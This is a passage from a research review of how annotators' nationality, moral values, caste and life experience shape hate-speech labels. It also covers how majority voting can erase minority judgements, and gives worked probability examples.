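- Loyalty: cooperating with one's own group and competing with outsiders.
- Authority: deference to legitimate authority and defence of tradition.
- Purity: avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination.

People who scored higher on Care or Purity tended to find more comments offensive. Differences in these two values also accounted for part of the gap between regions, though the estimated effects were small (0.034 for Care and 0.007 for Purity).

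Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% between countries and 0.7% between regions. The researchers concluded that individual moral values shape judgements of offence far more than geography does.

The 39.5% covers every lasting difference between raters, including how readily someone uses the top of a scale, and moral values are only part of that. Davani and colleagues also split each person's Care score into the national average and the person's distance from it. People one point above their national average gave ratings 0.14 points higher. A one-point difference between national averages went with a rise of 0.27 points, but with only 21 countries the researchers couldn't rule out chance (p = 0.087). The effect of individual Care scores is therefore better established than the national effect, but not necessarily bigger.

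The dataset paper's results are somewhat different. Davani and colleagues grouped participants with similar moral scores into six clusters, then compared agreement within each cluster to agreement across clusters. They did the same for the eight regions. Regions were the more consistent grouping. One moral cluster was more cohesive than any region, but the others ranged from slightly cohesive to less cohesive than chance would predict.

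A later study, *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026), randomly divided D3CODE's annotators into two similar halves and analysed each separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both halves. Care was the only personal characteristic that predicted ratings by itself in both.

Of the moral values D3CODE measures, purity has the closest link to caste. But D3CODE selected comments that mention gender, sexual orientation or religion, not caste, so its data can't show whether people who care a great deal about purity would be more or less offended by a casteist remark.

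### How much is chance

Suppose that 60% of a population would find a certain post offensive. A researcher picks five people at random and keeps the majority's answer. The probability that at least three of the five find the post offensive is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.683

So the panel labels the post offensive about 68% of the time and harmless about 32% of the time. If the researcher picks a second panel from the same population, the probability that the two labels differ is 2 × 0.683 × 0.317, or about 43%. If one panel had been called "Britain" and the other "Singapore", that disagreement would have looked like a cultural difference.

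The problem is worst for posts that divide people evenly:

| Share of the population that finds the post offensive | How often two five-person majorities disagree |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 43% |
| 70% | 27% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 2% |

Larger panels reduce disagreement, but slowly. If 60% of people would judge a post offensive, the majorities of two 25-person panels would still disagree about 26% of the time.

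Chance disagreement becomes more likely as more countries are compared. If 80% of people in every country found a post offensive, five national panels of five people, each deciding by majority vote, would all give it the same label only about 74% of the time. In CREHate, all five countries agreed on 56.2% of posts, so some of the disagreement over the other 43.8% could be due to chance rather than culture.

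Lee and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the disagreement between countries. For each post, they pooled the 25 labels from all five countries, drew two random groups of five, and took each group's majority label. They calculated how often the two groups agreed across the whole dataset, and repeated the process 100,000 times. If nationality made no difference, two national panels would agree about as often as two random groups. Bui and colleagues ran the same test on their memes. The table gives the share of items on which two groups disagreed.

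| Groups compared | CREHate | Multi3Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups of mixed nationality | 19% | 21% |
| Two countries, on average | 21% | 26% |
| Closest two countries | 16% (Australia and Britain) | 22% (United States and Germany) |
| Furthest two countries | 26% (Singapore and South Africa) | 33% (United States and India) |

Most of the disagreement between countries also appears between groups that mix nationalities. In CREHate, an average pair of countries differed on about two more posts in every hundred than random groups did, and Australia and Britain differed on fewer. Singapore and South Africa differed on 7 more posts per hundred than random groups, and the United States and India on 12 more. Both gaps are much too large to be due to chance (8.4 and 6.0 standard deviations), though standard deviations here measure how certain we can be that a difference exists rather than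 its size.

This test probably makes culture look less important than it is. If a post offends 90% of people in one country and 10% in another, two panels from the same country would disagree about it only 2% of the time. Two panels drawn from both populations combined would disagree half the time, almost entirely because of the difference between the countries, but the test would count that disagreement as chance. It would be better to compare each national panel with a second panel from the same country, but CREHate has too few labels for this, with only five per post from each country.

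*Seeing Hate Differently* (2025) compared individuals from CREHate's five countries and found that two Singaporeans agreed less often than a Singaporean and an American. Singapore also had the lowest alpha in CREHate, at 0.344. Even the highest, 0.462 in the United States, is well below the usual minimum of 0.667.

Davani and colleagues controlled for chance with a multilevel regression, which treats each rating as the sum of an overall average, the rater's strictness, the comment's offensiveness, the region's effect, and leftover noise. A region counts as having an effect only if its raters differ from others by more than would be expected from a few strict or lenient individuals happening to live there.

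Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, applied similar models to eight datasets, including D3CODE and CREHate. These were the only datasets they found, after searching 1,062 records, that recorded both where annotators came from and basic facts such as age and gender. They sorted annotators into "cultural zones", which are groups of countries with a shared history and similar answers to an international survey of values.

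A person's zone explained about 5% of the differences in strictness between D3CODE's raters. In CREHate it explained 0.4%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Once the model also accounted for age, gender and ethnicity, zone explained an additional 1.1% in CREHate, which was statistically significant. On these figures, a person's zone weakly predicts how harshly they will rate an average post.

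An average can hide large disagreements about particular posts. Saakyan and colleagues estimated that about 10% of items were "culturally sensitive", meaning that exactly one of up to four broad cultural groups would probably judge them unsafe. If the annotator pool doesn't include that group, the item is labelled safe.

Chance affects this estimate too. Suppose only two groups of five people have rated a post. If three people in one group and one in the other mark it unsafe, the researchers' formula gives a probability of about 0.58 that the post is culturally sensitive, which is above their cutoff of 0.5. Two panels from the same town could easily split that way by chance. With a cutoff of 0.7, the share of items classed as sensitive falls to about 3%, which seems the safer figure.

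### How closely models match each country

Lee and colleagues also asked five language models whether each CREHate post was hateful and compared the answers with each country's labels. The most accurate model, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, matched the American labels on 80.6% of posts, the British on 79.7%, both the Australian and the South African on 78.0%, and the Singaporean on 74.7%.

Noisier labels in Singapore probably don't explain the gap on their own. When the researchers looked only at posts on which all five annotators in a country had agreed, GPT-4 matched 95.3% of the labels for the United States and 87.1% for Singapore. The comparison isn't exact, because each country's annotators were unanimous about a different set of posts.

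The other models showed less of a pattern. GPT-3.5 did best on British labels and worst on South African ones. Flan-T5, an open model from Google, scored between 67.5% and 68.6% for every country and did worst on American labels.

Multi3Hate found a stronger tilt towards American judgements. Bui and colleagues tested five large models that can read images on memes in five languages, with and without the caption typed into the prompt. In 42 of the 50 combinations, the model matched American labels best, and in 30 it matched Indian labels worst. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o matched 75.8% of American labels and 63.1% of Indian labels on the English memes.

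Models may agree more with American annotators partly because those annotators labelled the fewest memes hateful. A model that rarely labels memes hateful would match them better, even without any information about American culture.

In both studies, the models matched a country's labels roughly as often as a human panel from another country did. GPT-4 matched American labels 80.6% of the time, close to the average match of 78.8% between two countries' labels in CREHate. GPT-4o matched Indian labels slightly less often than the American panel, which matched them 67% of the time.

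Telling a model which country to consider did not help. When GPT-4 was asked whether a post was hateful in Singapore, its agreement with Singaporean labels fell from 74.7% to 73.3%. Naming India in the English prompt lowered GPT-4o's score on Indian labels by about three points. Writing the prompt in Hindi raised its score by one point, which could be chance.

Further training worked better. Bui and colleagues trained a small version of Qwen2-VL, a Chinese open model, on Indian labels. On memes outside its training data, it then agreed with Indian labels 69.4% of the time, up from 62.3%. But training on Chinese labels instead raised agreement with Indian labels to 68.8%, so most of the gain came from learning the task rather than anything specific to India.

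When Davani and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with the majority judgement in each D3CODE region, they matched Latin America and the Arab countries most closely, and East Asia and Oceania least. Older toxicity classifiers therefore don't necessarily lean towards the United States. The researchers suggest that this pattern may reflect crowdsourcing's reliance on workers in poorer countries. Perspective also generally gave fairly high scores, which would bring it closer to regions that rated more comments offensive.

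The models tested in CREHate and Multi3Hate are now several generations old. A more recent paper, *CALM* (2026), proposes a method for making language models more aware of culture. It reports better accuracy than earlier approaches on the CREHate posts with unanimous national labels.

Saakyan and colleagues gave GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash a harder task, predicting how each of four cultural groups would judge an item, and trained two smaller open models to do the same. On CREHate, all four models did better than always answering "unsafe". They did not consistently do so on D3CODE, the only one of the three test datasets that covered all four groups.

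These results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, because GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash are small models. The verdicts they had to predict were also unstable, since a group's verdict on an item could rest on as few as three people. Even a perfect model of public opinion would often miss a verdict that a different three people would have reversed.

### What "country" leaves out

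All three studies use where people live or their nationality as a proxy for culture, but the national panels also differed in other ways. In CREHate, 73% of the South African annotators and 60% of the Singaporeans were in their twenties, compared with 3% of the Americans. The researchers also hired through different crowdsourcing companies in Singapore and the United States. Some of what looks like a Singaporean view of hate speech may therefore be the view of young people who use a particular app.

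Singapore also shows how a national label can hide a minority's views. CREHate recorded every Singaporean annotator's race as "Asian", without distinguishing between Chinese, Malay and Indian Singaporeans. About 5% of the annotators were Muslim, and none reported being Hindu. One post in the dataset complains that Malays, most of whom are Muslim, have a sickening "holier than thou" attitude. It was labelled hateful in Australia and Britain but not in Singapore. The data can't show whether any of the five Singaporeans who judged it was Malay.

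Online hostility in Singapore also varies with language. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) used a language model to label 1.76 million comments in English, Chinese and Malay that mentioned any of eleven identity groups. The three language communities differed most in whom they attacked and less in how and why they did so. The study covers what people write rather than what offends them, but a panel that reads only English would struggle to judge much of it.

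Multi3Hate's Indian labels came from 66 people who worked in Hindi, 94% of whom had at least a bachelor's degree. D3CODE's 444 Indian participants all reported a high level of English. These language requirements probably exclude many poorer people and speakers of other Indian languages. Multi3Hate's published breakdown of its annotators does not include caste. D3CODE did not analyse caste because Davani and colleagues wanted categories that people recognise in every country.

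The material in Multi3Hate has a similar gap. Its political topics come from issues in an American election, and its religious memes concern Christianity, Islam and Judaism. The researchers also looked for Hindu memes but found too few that met their criteria. An Indian panel and an American panel could therefore agree on every meme in the dataset and still disagree about a casteist joke.

Recruiting a representative Indian panel would not be enough to fix this. About a sixth of Indians belong to the Scheduled Castes, so a randomly chosen panel of five would have a 40% chance of including none of them and about a 3.5% chance of including three or more. Under a majority vote, a post could be labelled harmless for India even if every Dalit in the country found it hateful.

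## How annotators' own lives change their labels

People from the same country can label a post differently because of what they believe or what has happened to them. Most of the evidence for this comes from North America and concerns race, gender and sexuality. Nobody appears to have measured whether Dalit and dominant-caste annotators label the same posts differently, so any claim about caste has to be inferred from these cases.

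### Attitudes and race in the United States

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 short posts were. Five had anti-Black content, five contained swearing, and five were harmless posts in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. Participants then answered questionnaires about their beliefs, including the Modern Racism Scale, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment towards racial minorities.

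The table shows how participants' attitudes correlated with their ratings of racism. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Participant's attitude | Anti-Black posts | African American English posts |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (not quite significant) |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.47 | not significant |
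| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | not significant |

People who scored higher on racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less racist and the dialect posts more racist. The first effect is far stronger. Based on the squared correlations, belief scores and racism ratings share about a third of their variation for the anti-Black posts and less than 1% for the dialect posts.

The strong correlation is partly circular, because one of the anti-Black posts expresses nearly the same belief that the scale measures. The post claims that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal", and someone who agreed with it would be unlikely to call it racist. Dataset builders still need to know that annotators' opinions about racism will affect their labels, but the correlation may reveal little beyond those opinions.

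Race mattered less than attitudes did. On average, Black participants rated the offensiveness of the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5, and white participants rated it 3.59. The difference of 0.3 standard deviations is usually considered small. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found these posts, or in how offensive they found the dialect posts. But only 13% of the participants were Black, so the study could have missed a small difference.

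Sap and colleagues ran a second study that was closer to ordinary dataset building. From a pool of 173 participants, two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each of 571 posts. Participants with higher racist-belief scores again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist, though the statistical evidence was weaker. For posts in African American English, politics predicted ratings better than the racism scale did. Conservatives rated these posts as more offensive and more racist, especially when they contained the form of the n-word that many Black Americans have reclaimed. Research from 2019 had already shown that classifiers too often flag this dialect as toxic, and ratings like these are one possible cause.

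The researchers also compared Perspective's scores with annotators' ratings of how racist anti-Black posts were. The scores correlated at 0.29 with ratings from people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with ratings from people low in them. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

### Effects that depend on the post

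Other studies suggest that labels depend on the match between the annotator and the target of a post. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) summarizes earlier research that found women were more likely than men to label posts about gender as sexist. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) reports that transgender women were especially sensitive to hate against gay, lesbian and bisexual people, while young adults underestimated hate against people with impaired hearing or sight.

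That paper also distinguishes disagreement from bias. If half of a group rates a post too harshly and the other half too leniently, the group disagrees a lot, but its average rating may be about right.

Maurer and colleagues reanalysed two more datasets, one on hate speech and one on offensive comments, with a model that accounted for each annotator's general strictness. No personal characteristic predicted the ratings by itself in either dataset. An earlier analysis of the offensive comments had found such effects, and Maurer and colleagues suggest that they disappeared because the new model accounted for strictness. Hateful words did, however, affect older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. The method is designed to push small, uncertain effects towards zero, so it could have missed weak ones.

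This suggests that comparing Dalits' and Brahmins' average toxicity ratings would be a poor test of whether caste affects labels. The two groups might give the same average rating to a thousand ordinary tweets and differ only on the twenty that mention reservation or someone's surname.

### Hiring members of the targeted group

Having members of the targeted group do the labelling is a natural response to these differences, because they are more likely to know the insults and understand what a remark implies. They may still disagree with one another.

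Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied this using reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves in solidarity or pride. They recruited 21 annotators through the AI research networks Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML. Black annotators labelled 100 posts containing the n-word, LGBTQ+ annotators labelled 100 containing a slur for gay men (the "f-word"), and women labelled 100 containing "bitch".

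Each annotator answered seven questions about every post, including whether the slur was derogatory and whom it targeted. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would want this if the author did not. The alphas below are averages over all seven questions.

| Word | Annotators | Average alpha | Alpha for "Is it derogatory?" |
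|---|---|---|---|
| f-word | 6 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| n-word | 6 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| "bitch" | 9 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

These values are very low. The averages include an optional question about a post's secondary context, on which agreement was close to zero, but even the highest agreement on any question was only 0.33.

Some of the disagreement came from missing information. When a tweet said that women wanted "a lemonade moment", one annotator took it as a reference to Beyoncé, who has an album called *Lemonade*, and another thought it was nonsense. Some posts used the f-slur in its British sense of a cigarette, and at least one used "bitch" for an actual dog. Annotators also struggled to distinguish reclaimed uses that expressed pride from those that expressed camaraderie. The researchers had chosen not to train them, so unfamiliarity with the categories probably explains part of the low agreement.

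One of the lowest alphas may be misleading. It was −0.06, for whether to report a post containing the n-word if its author was not Black. Alpha could be that low even though the annotators agreed about most posts, if nearly all the posts got the same answer. So the annotators may have agreed quite well that non-Black authors shouldn't use the word.

Chance and colleagues conclude that belonging to the same group doesn't ensure that annotators will produce a single reliable set of labels. Their results support this despite the small number of annotators, because a few members who disagree are enough to refute the idea that all members think alike. But the study had no panel of outsiders, so it can't show whether members agree with each other more or less than other people would. It also can't show how much Black or LGBTQ+ people generally disagree among themselves, because all the annotators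 came from networks connected with AI research.

The researchers interviewed seven of the annotators, and their answers suggest that "member of the targeted group" is often too broad a category. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as a word for gay men who are not trans. Another said that slurs in English and in their own native language reflect class and caste, and that the English f-word sounded more "chic" than its local equivalents.

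The same problem would arise with caste. A Dalit from Tamil Nadu might understand how humiliating it is to hear a caste name used as an insult, but not know that calling a Mali an onion is an insult in Rajasthan. Dalits also disagree about which words are acceptable. A dataset builder who hired one Dalit annotator would get that person's view. That would be better than having no Dalit view, but the builder shouldn't record it as the view of about 200 million people.

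### Annotators and an automated score

Chance and colleagues also compared their annotators with Perspective. For each post, they took the share of annotators who wanted it reported and subtracted Perspective's score for "identity attack". The table gives the average size of the gap, whether Perspective's score was too high or too low.

| Word | If the author belongs to the group | If the author does not |
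|---|---|---|
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| "bitch" | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective's scores for posts containing the n-word were much closer to what annotators wanted when they imagined an author who was not Black. Every post containing the word scored at least 0.40. A Black user quoting a song lyric with the word would therefore get a high score for a post that many Black annotators wanted left alone.

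The exact gaps deserve little weight because, with six annotators, one person's answer changes the share by 17 percentage points, and Perspective's score isn't an estimate of how many people would object. The difference between 0.42 and 0.14 is still large enough to suggest that the system scores the word as if an outsider had written it. The researchers don't want platforms to solve this by guessing each author's race, because that would require surveillance of the people it is meant to help.

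### Asking annotators to recall their own experience

Annotators might not think of their own relevant experience while working through a long list of posts. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tested whether a short conversation beforehand would change annotators' labels.

The researchers recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada. Half had direct experience of the topic they would label, such as having migrated, belonging to a minority religion or being gay. Each person labelled ten posts about immigration, religion or gender. The researchers created all 30 posts to be ambiguous and free of slurs. One reads, "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable."

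Sixty of the participants first read a short story about a local dispute, such as a town meeting on housing for migrants. A language model then asked them up to five questions about their own lives and turned the answers into a first-person account, which they could reread while labelling. The other 44 labelled the posts without these steps.

| | No conversation | Conversation first |
|---|---|---|
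| Average harm rating, out of 5 | 2.78 | 3.12 |
| Posts rated "clearly harmful" | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| Posts rated "not harmful" | 23.2% | 17.3% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.111 | 0.066 |

The conversation was associated with higher harm ratings (p = 0.029) and lower agreement among annotators. Agreement, measured by alpha, fell for the posts on religion and gender but rose slightly for those on immigration, from 0.082 to 0.096. All of these alphas are close to zero, which isn't surprising, because the researchers picked posts that they expected people with different backgrounds to read differently.

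Selecting people for relevant experience had no detectable effect on harm ratings by itself (p = 0.61), though people with that experience felt the posts had more to do with them. The conversation raised harm ratings in both groups, more so among people without relevant experience. Many of them had other experiences to draw on; in the gender scenario, for example, some referred to their class or the region where they grew up.

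The researchers also analysed the written explanations of 24 participants. Without the conversation, 21% of the explanations appealed to the annotator's own experience, group membership or familiarity with a kind of rhetoric, compared with 51% with it. Participants were about as confident in their readings as before.

#### Why lower agreement could count as success

Munir and colleagues count the fall in agreement as a success because they think the conversation brought out differences that were already there. They hold a view called perspectivism, which treats conflicting labels as legitimate readings by people in different positions. On this view, a dataset should record the range of readings in a population, and annotators who ignore their own experience leave part of that range out. Most dataset builders train annotators to apply the same definition in the same way, and would see lower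 agreement as a failure.

This is reasonable if the new labels are closer to what people would say after careful thought. But carelessness also lowers agreement. Munir and colleagues point out that participants who had the conversation wrote explanations as long as the others' and did not spend significantly less time on each post, which makes carelessness unlikely.

#### Whether participants sensed what the researchers wanted

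A more serious worry is that participants guessed what the researchers were looking for from hints in the study, which psychologists call demand characteristics. After answering several questions about their personal experience and seeing a written account of it beside each post, they might have concluded that a good participant would find hidden harm.

Munir and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the fall in agreement counts against it. They argue that ratings should have moved closer together if everyone had sensed the same expectation.

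This argument works only if most participants respond to the hint in the same way. Suppose ten people would each rate a post 2 out of 5, and a hint persuades five of them to say 4. The average rises from 2 to 3 and agreement falls, though nobody has found anything new in the post. The researchers examined 12 participants' explanations after a conversation, and two of those participants ended all ten of their explanations with the same sentence. That looks more like an attempt to satisfy the task than fresh reflection on each post.

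Two other results fit the researchers' explanation better, because a simple wish to please by finding harm wouldn't produce them. Average harm ratings for posts purely about gender barely changed (2.94 without the conversation and 2.88 with it), while the ratings became more spread out. Some people also used their own background to explain why a post was harmless.

The researchers compared 12 of the language model's accounts with the original conversations and found that five contained something the participant's answers did not support. Some annotators may therefore have been responding to details about their lives that the model had added.

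A future study could test the rival explanation by including plainly harmless posts. If the conversation raised harm ratings for a post about the weather, participants would probably be guessing at what the researchers wanted. Giving the comparison group an equally long conversation about an unrelated topic, such as favourite meals, would also help.

### The Uli dataset

Both of these studies asked people to answer questions that researchers had written. *The Uli Dataset* (Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues, 2023) gave South Asian activists and researchers a larger role. The team was building Uli, a browser tool that hides abusive posts from people who are often targets of gendered abuse. The team interviewed more than thirty people who worked on gender and minority rights and used their answers to decide what the tool should detect.

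The interviewees did not worry much about over-flagging because the tool hides posts only from the person using it. They wanted it to catch abuse that platforms leave up because it breaks no rule. A platform that used the resulting labels to delete posts for everyone would apply a broader definition of abuse than most platforms intend.

The project began with two questions, whether a post was gendered abuse and whether its language was explicit or aggressive. When pairs of annotators discussed their disagreements, it turned out that they had been imagining different situations, including different people on the receiving end. The team therefore split the first question in two. The final questions were:

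- Is the post gendered abuse when it is not directed at a person of marginalised gender or sexuality?
- Is it gendered abuse when it is directed at such a person?
- Is it explicit or aggressive?

Sixteen annotators stayed to the end and labelled between 7,600 and 8,000 tweets in each of Hindi, Tamil and Indian English. They all described themselves as on the LGBTQ+ spectrum, and most did research or activism on gender and sexuality.

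#### How caste entered the data

At least a third of the annotators said they came from vulnerable religious or caste backgrounds, specifically Muslim and Dalit. Arora and colleagues don't say how many were Dalit or break down the labels by caste, so the dataset includes labels from some Dalit annotators but doesn't show whether they labelled differently from the rest.

None of the three questions is about caste. The annotators believed that any hate speech directed at a person of marginalised gender is gendered abuse. On that view, "quotawala" would get a yes to the second question if the target was a Dalit woman, even though the word has nothing to do with gender. The dataset can therefore include caste abuse, but users can't identify it from the labels.

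#### Where the annotators disagreed

| Krippendorff's alpha | English | Hindi | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse when not directed at such a person | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Abuse when directed at such a person | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Explicit or aggressive | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

Agreement was lowest on the second question in every language. Annotators have to imagine a target to answer it, and they can imagine different ones. The researchers had removed user names from the tweets, so they couldn't see whom a reply was addressing. Agreement was higher in Tamil than in the other two languages, and Arora and colleagues don't know whether the tweets, the instructions or the annotators explain the difference.

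For 6,058 tweets, about a quarter of the total, at least one annotator gave different answers to the first two questions. The published counts for individual annotators include 5,956 cases of "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, as one would expect for remarks that become abusive because of their target. They also include 1,035 cases of the reverse, which would mean that a post is abusive only when it is not directed at a person of marginalised gender or sexuality. One Hindi annotator accounts for 412 of these.

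Unclear instructions might explain some of the disagreements. Arora and colleagues initially describe the second question as the broader one, but in their final definitions, the first question covers posts that become abusive only because of their target. If the annotators' guidelines contained the same contradiction, some of the apparent disagreement about abuse was confusion about which question covered those posts.

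Roughly four-fifths of the tweets in each language have a label from only one annotator, so nobody can tell whether another annotator would have agreed. The label for a casteist tweet may depend on whether it went to a Dalit annotator. The project released every individual label rather than just the majority's answer, so users can at least see disagreements on the tweets that several people labelled.

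### What is known about annotators' caste

No published study appears to compare toxicity labels from Dalit and dominant-caste annotators, though Sap and colleagues named caste in India as a subject for future research. The claim that an annotator's caste affects these labels is therefore an inference, though a plausible one, from studies of race, gender and country.

Datasets cover caste as a topic much more often than they report the caste of their annotators. Three of the five Indian hate speech datasets listed in *HateDay* (2024) include caste as a target category. *The ComMA Dataset V0.2* (2021), which describes a multilingual dataset with a "casteist/classist" label, reports the age, religion, region and education of eight annotators, and the political leanings of most of them, but not their caste.

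In a test on 208 Bengali comments, three of that project's annotators had an agreement score (alpha) of 0.49 on the casteist/classist label, the lowest for any category in that language. Their castes may have contributed to the disagreement, as may the vague wording of many comments, but nobody can check the effect of caste because it wasn't recorded. *IndiBias* (2024), a dataset for testing language models for Indian stereotypes, also leaves out caste when describing its annotators, giving only their gender, age and, for some, religion.

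The closest thing to usable data comes from a pilot project on Indian election tweets. In *Crowdsourcing annotations for harmful content classifiers*, Chakraborti, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) asked 17 annotators whether a platform should remove, demote, promote or leave alone each of 333 tweets. They also recorded each annotator's official caste category, in a column headed "Ethnicity". Three annotators belonged to the Scheduled Castes, one to the Other Backward Classes and 13 to the "General" category, which covers everyone outside the official lists of disadvantaged groups.

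The researchers analysed disagreement on these tweets across all the annotators together, and they would have learned little from comparing castes. All three Scheduled Caste annotators were students from West Bengal aged 22 to 24, while the General group included people in their forties and people from several other states, so any difference between the groups could have been due to age or region. The researchers had also chosen the tweets for their connection to political parties and the election, so few may have concerned caste.

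The official categories are an imperfect guide. A Dalit Christian, for example, would not count as Scheduled Caste and could appear in such a table as "General". The pilot lists one Christian annotator in that category, and the table doesn't show whether that person has experienced caste discrimination.

#### How far the evidence on race carries over

In the American studies, nearly everyone could understand the anti-Black posts, and people differed mainly in whether they objected to them. With caste abuse, some annotators may not recognise that "go and mend shoes" refers to caste, while others may recognise it and see nothing wrong. A dominant-caste annotator from the same village as a Dalit may fully understand the insult. Caste might therefore matter less than region for recognising abuse, and more for judging how serious it is.

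Attitudes could also matter more than caste membership, just as they mattered more than race in Sap and colleagues' study. An annotator who thinks caste discrimination ended long ago is probably more likely to treat "quotawala" as fair comment on reservation. Such beliefs may be more common in dominant castes, but many members of those castes oppose the caste system, and some Dalits dislike reservation. A study that recorded only caste would miss these differences.

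#### Why researchers seldom record caste

Asking annotators about their caste can put them at risk. Part of the study by Kain and colleagues covers hate that people receive for asserting their identity, and some Dalit women post only under assumed names. An annotator who hides their caste at work would have good reason to skip the question or answer it falsely.

Removing names may not be enough to keep annotators anonymous. The Uli project had five or six annotators per language and listed all but one of them as authors on its paper. If it had published "Dalit" next to one set of Tamil labels, readers might have worked out who that annotator was and how they had judged thousands of abusive tweets.

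Asking annotators about their lives can also distress them. Several participants in Munir and colleagues' study described discrimination, hostility to their religion or insecure immigration status during the conversations. A similar project on caste would ask Dalit annotators to recall humiliations before reading casteist posts, probably for modest pay.

Some people from dominant castes would say that a question about caste doesn't apply to them. In "Caste and Castelessness", an essay cited in a report from the Centre for Internet and Society, the sociologist Satish Deshpande argues that inherited advantages let these people think of themselves as casteless. They can attribute their success to education and merit, while people from disadvantaged castes have to name their caste to claim legal protection. The category "General" encourages this because it describes people only by their absence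 from a list. If Dalit annotators state their caste and others answer "none", a researcher can't tell which of the others are Brahmins and which are unwilling to say.

#### What a proper comparison would need

A useful study would have to be fairly large. Suppose that Dalit and dominant-caste annotators differed by 0.3 standard deviations, the same as the gap between Black and white participants' offensiveness ratings in Sap and colleagues' first study. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, with one average rating per person, researchers would need about

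2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 174

people in each group. With three people in one group and 13 in the other, as in the election pilot, the difference would have to be about six times as large.

Both groups should label the same posts, which should include different kinds of caste reference, such as open slurs, remarks about surnames and jobs, arguments over reservation, and Dalits' own accounts of abuse. The annotators should come from the same regions and have similar levels of education, so that researchers don't mistake a difference between villages and cities for one between castes. Researchers should also ask the annotators about their attitudes to caste, and have a second panel from each group label the posts to show how much disagreement arises by chance.

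Researchers could protect participants by collecting caste separately from names and publishing results only for large groups. Others could not then reanalyse individual labels by caste, but the results would still show whether the two groups differed, and on which kinds of post.

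## How disagreeing judgements become one label

Dataset builders usually settle disagreements by majority vote, which keeps each post's most common label and drops the rest. This is sensible when the dissenting annotator clicked the wrong button, but it can also discard the label of the only annotator who understood the post.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A post contains a coded caste insult. One in ten of the available annotators is Dalit. Of the Dalit annotators, 90% would recognise the insult and mark the post hateful, and 20% of the others would do so. The probability that a randomly chosen annotator marks it hateful is

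0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27

If three annotators chosen at random judge the post, the probability that at least two of them mark it hateful is

3 × 0.27² × 0.73 + 0.27³ ≈ 0.18

So the post enters the dataset as harmless about 82% of the time. With three Dalit annotators, the probability of a hateful label is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³, or about 97%.

| Dalit annotators on the panel of three | Probability that the majority says "hateful" |
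|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 85% |
| 3 | 97% |

Adding one Dalit annotator helps much less than adding two, because one person isn't a majority on a panel of three. Hiring more people from the same pool makes things worse, because a larger panel follows the pool's majority more reliably. With 25 annotators chosen at random, the probability of a hateful label falls below 1%.

Nobody has measured how often annotators recognise caste insults, but there is evidence that majority votes represent some groups better than others. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compared individual annotators with the majority on eight labelling tasks. On many of them, a significant proportion of annotators had very low agreement with the majority label, and agreement sometimes varied significantly between social groups.

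*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that majority votes can also make a dataset inconsistent, because different people judge different posts. If ten posts contained the invented insult and a new random panel judged each one, about two would be labelled hateful and eight harmless. A model trained on these posts would get contradictory labels for the same insult.

Some dataset builders remove unreliable annotators before taking the vote. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, warn that this can exclude valid minority opinions. An annotator who repeatedly labels posts toxic when everyone else considers them harmless may look careless, even if the posts contain caste insults.

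More elaborate methods can have the same problem. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of ways to handle disagreement, describes a family of methods that dates back to Dawid and Skene (1979). These methods assume that each post has one true label, estimate each annotator's error rate, and give more weight to annotators who seem more accurate. If most annotators miss caste insults, these methods may well label those posts "harmless" and count the Dalit annotators' correct answers as errors.

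### Applying one rule or reporting many views

Whether a majority vote makes sense depends on what the annotators were supposed to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, in which everyone applies the same written rule whatever they think of it, from descriptive annotation, in which everyone reports their own view.

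Prescriptive annotation suits a platform that must enforce one policy consistently. Disagreement then means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear, and a vote is a reasonable way to correct occasional mistakes. Descriptive annotation suits a researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful, and reducing their answers to one label discards the differences the researcher wants to study.

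Röttger and colleagues tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts with three groups of 20 annotators. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which also corrects for agreement by chance.

| What annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
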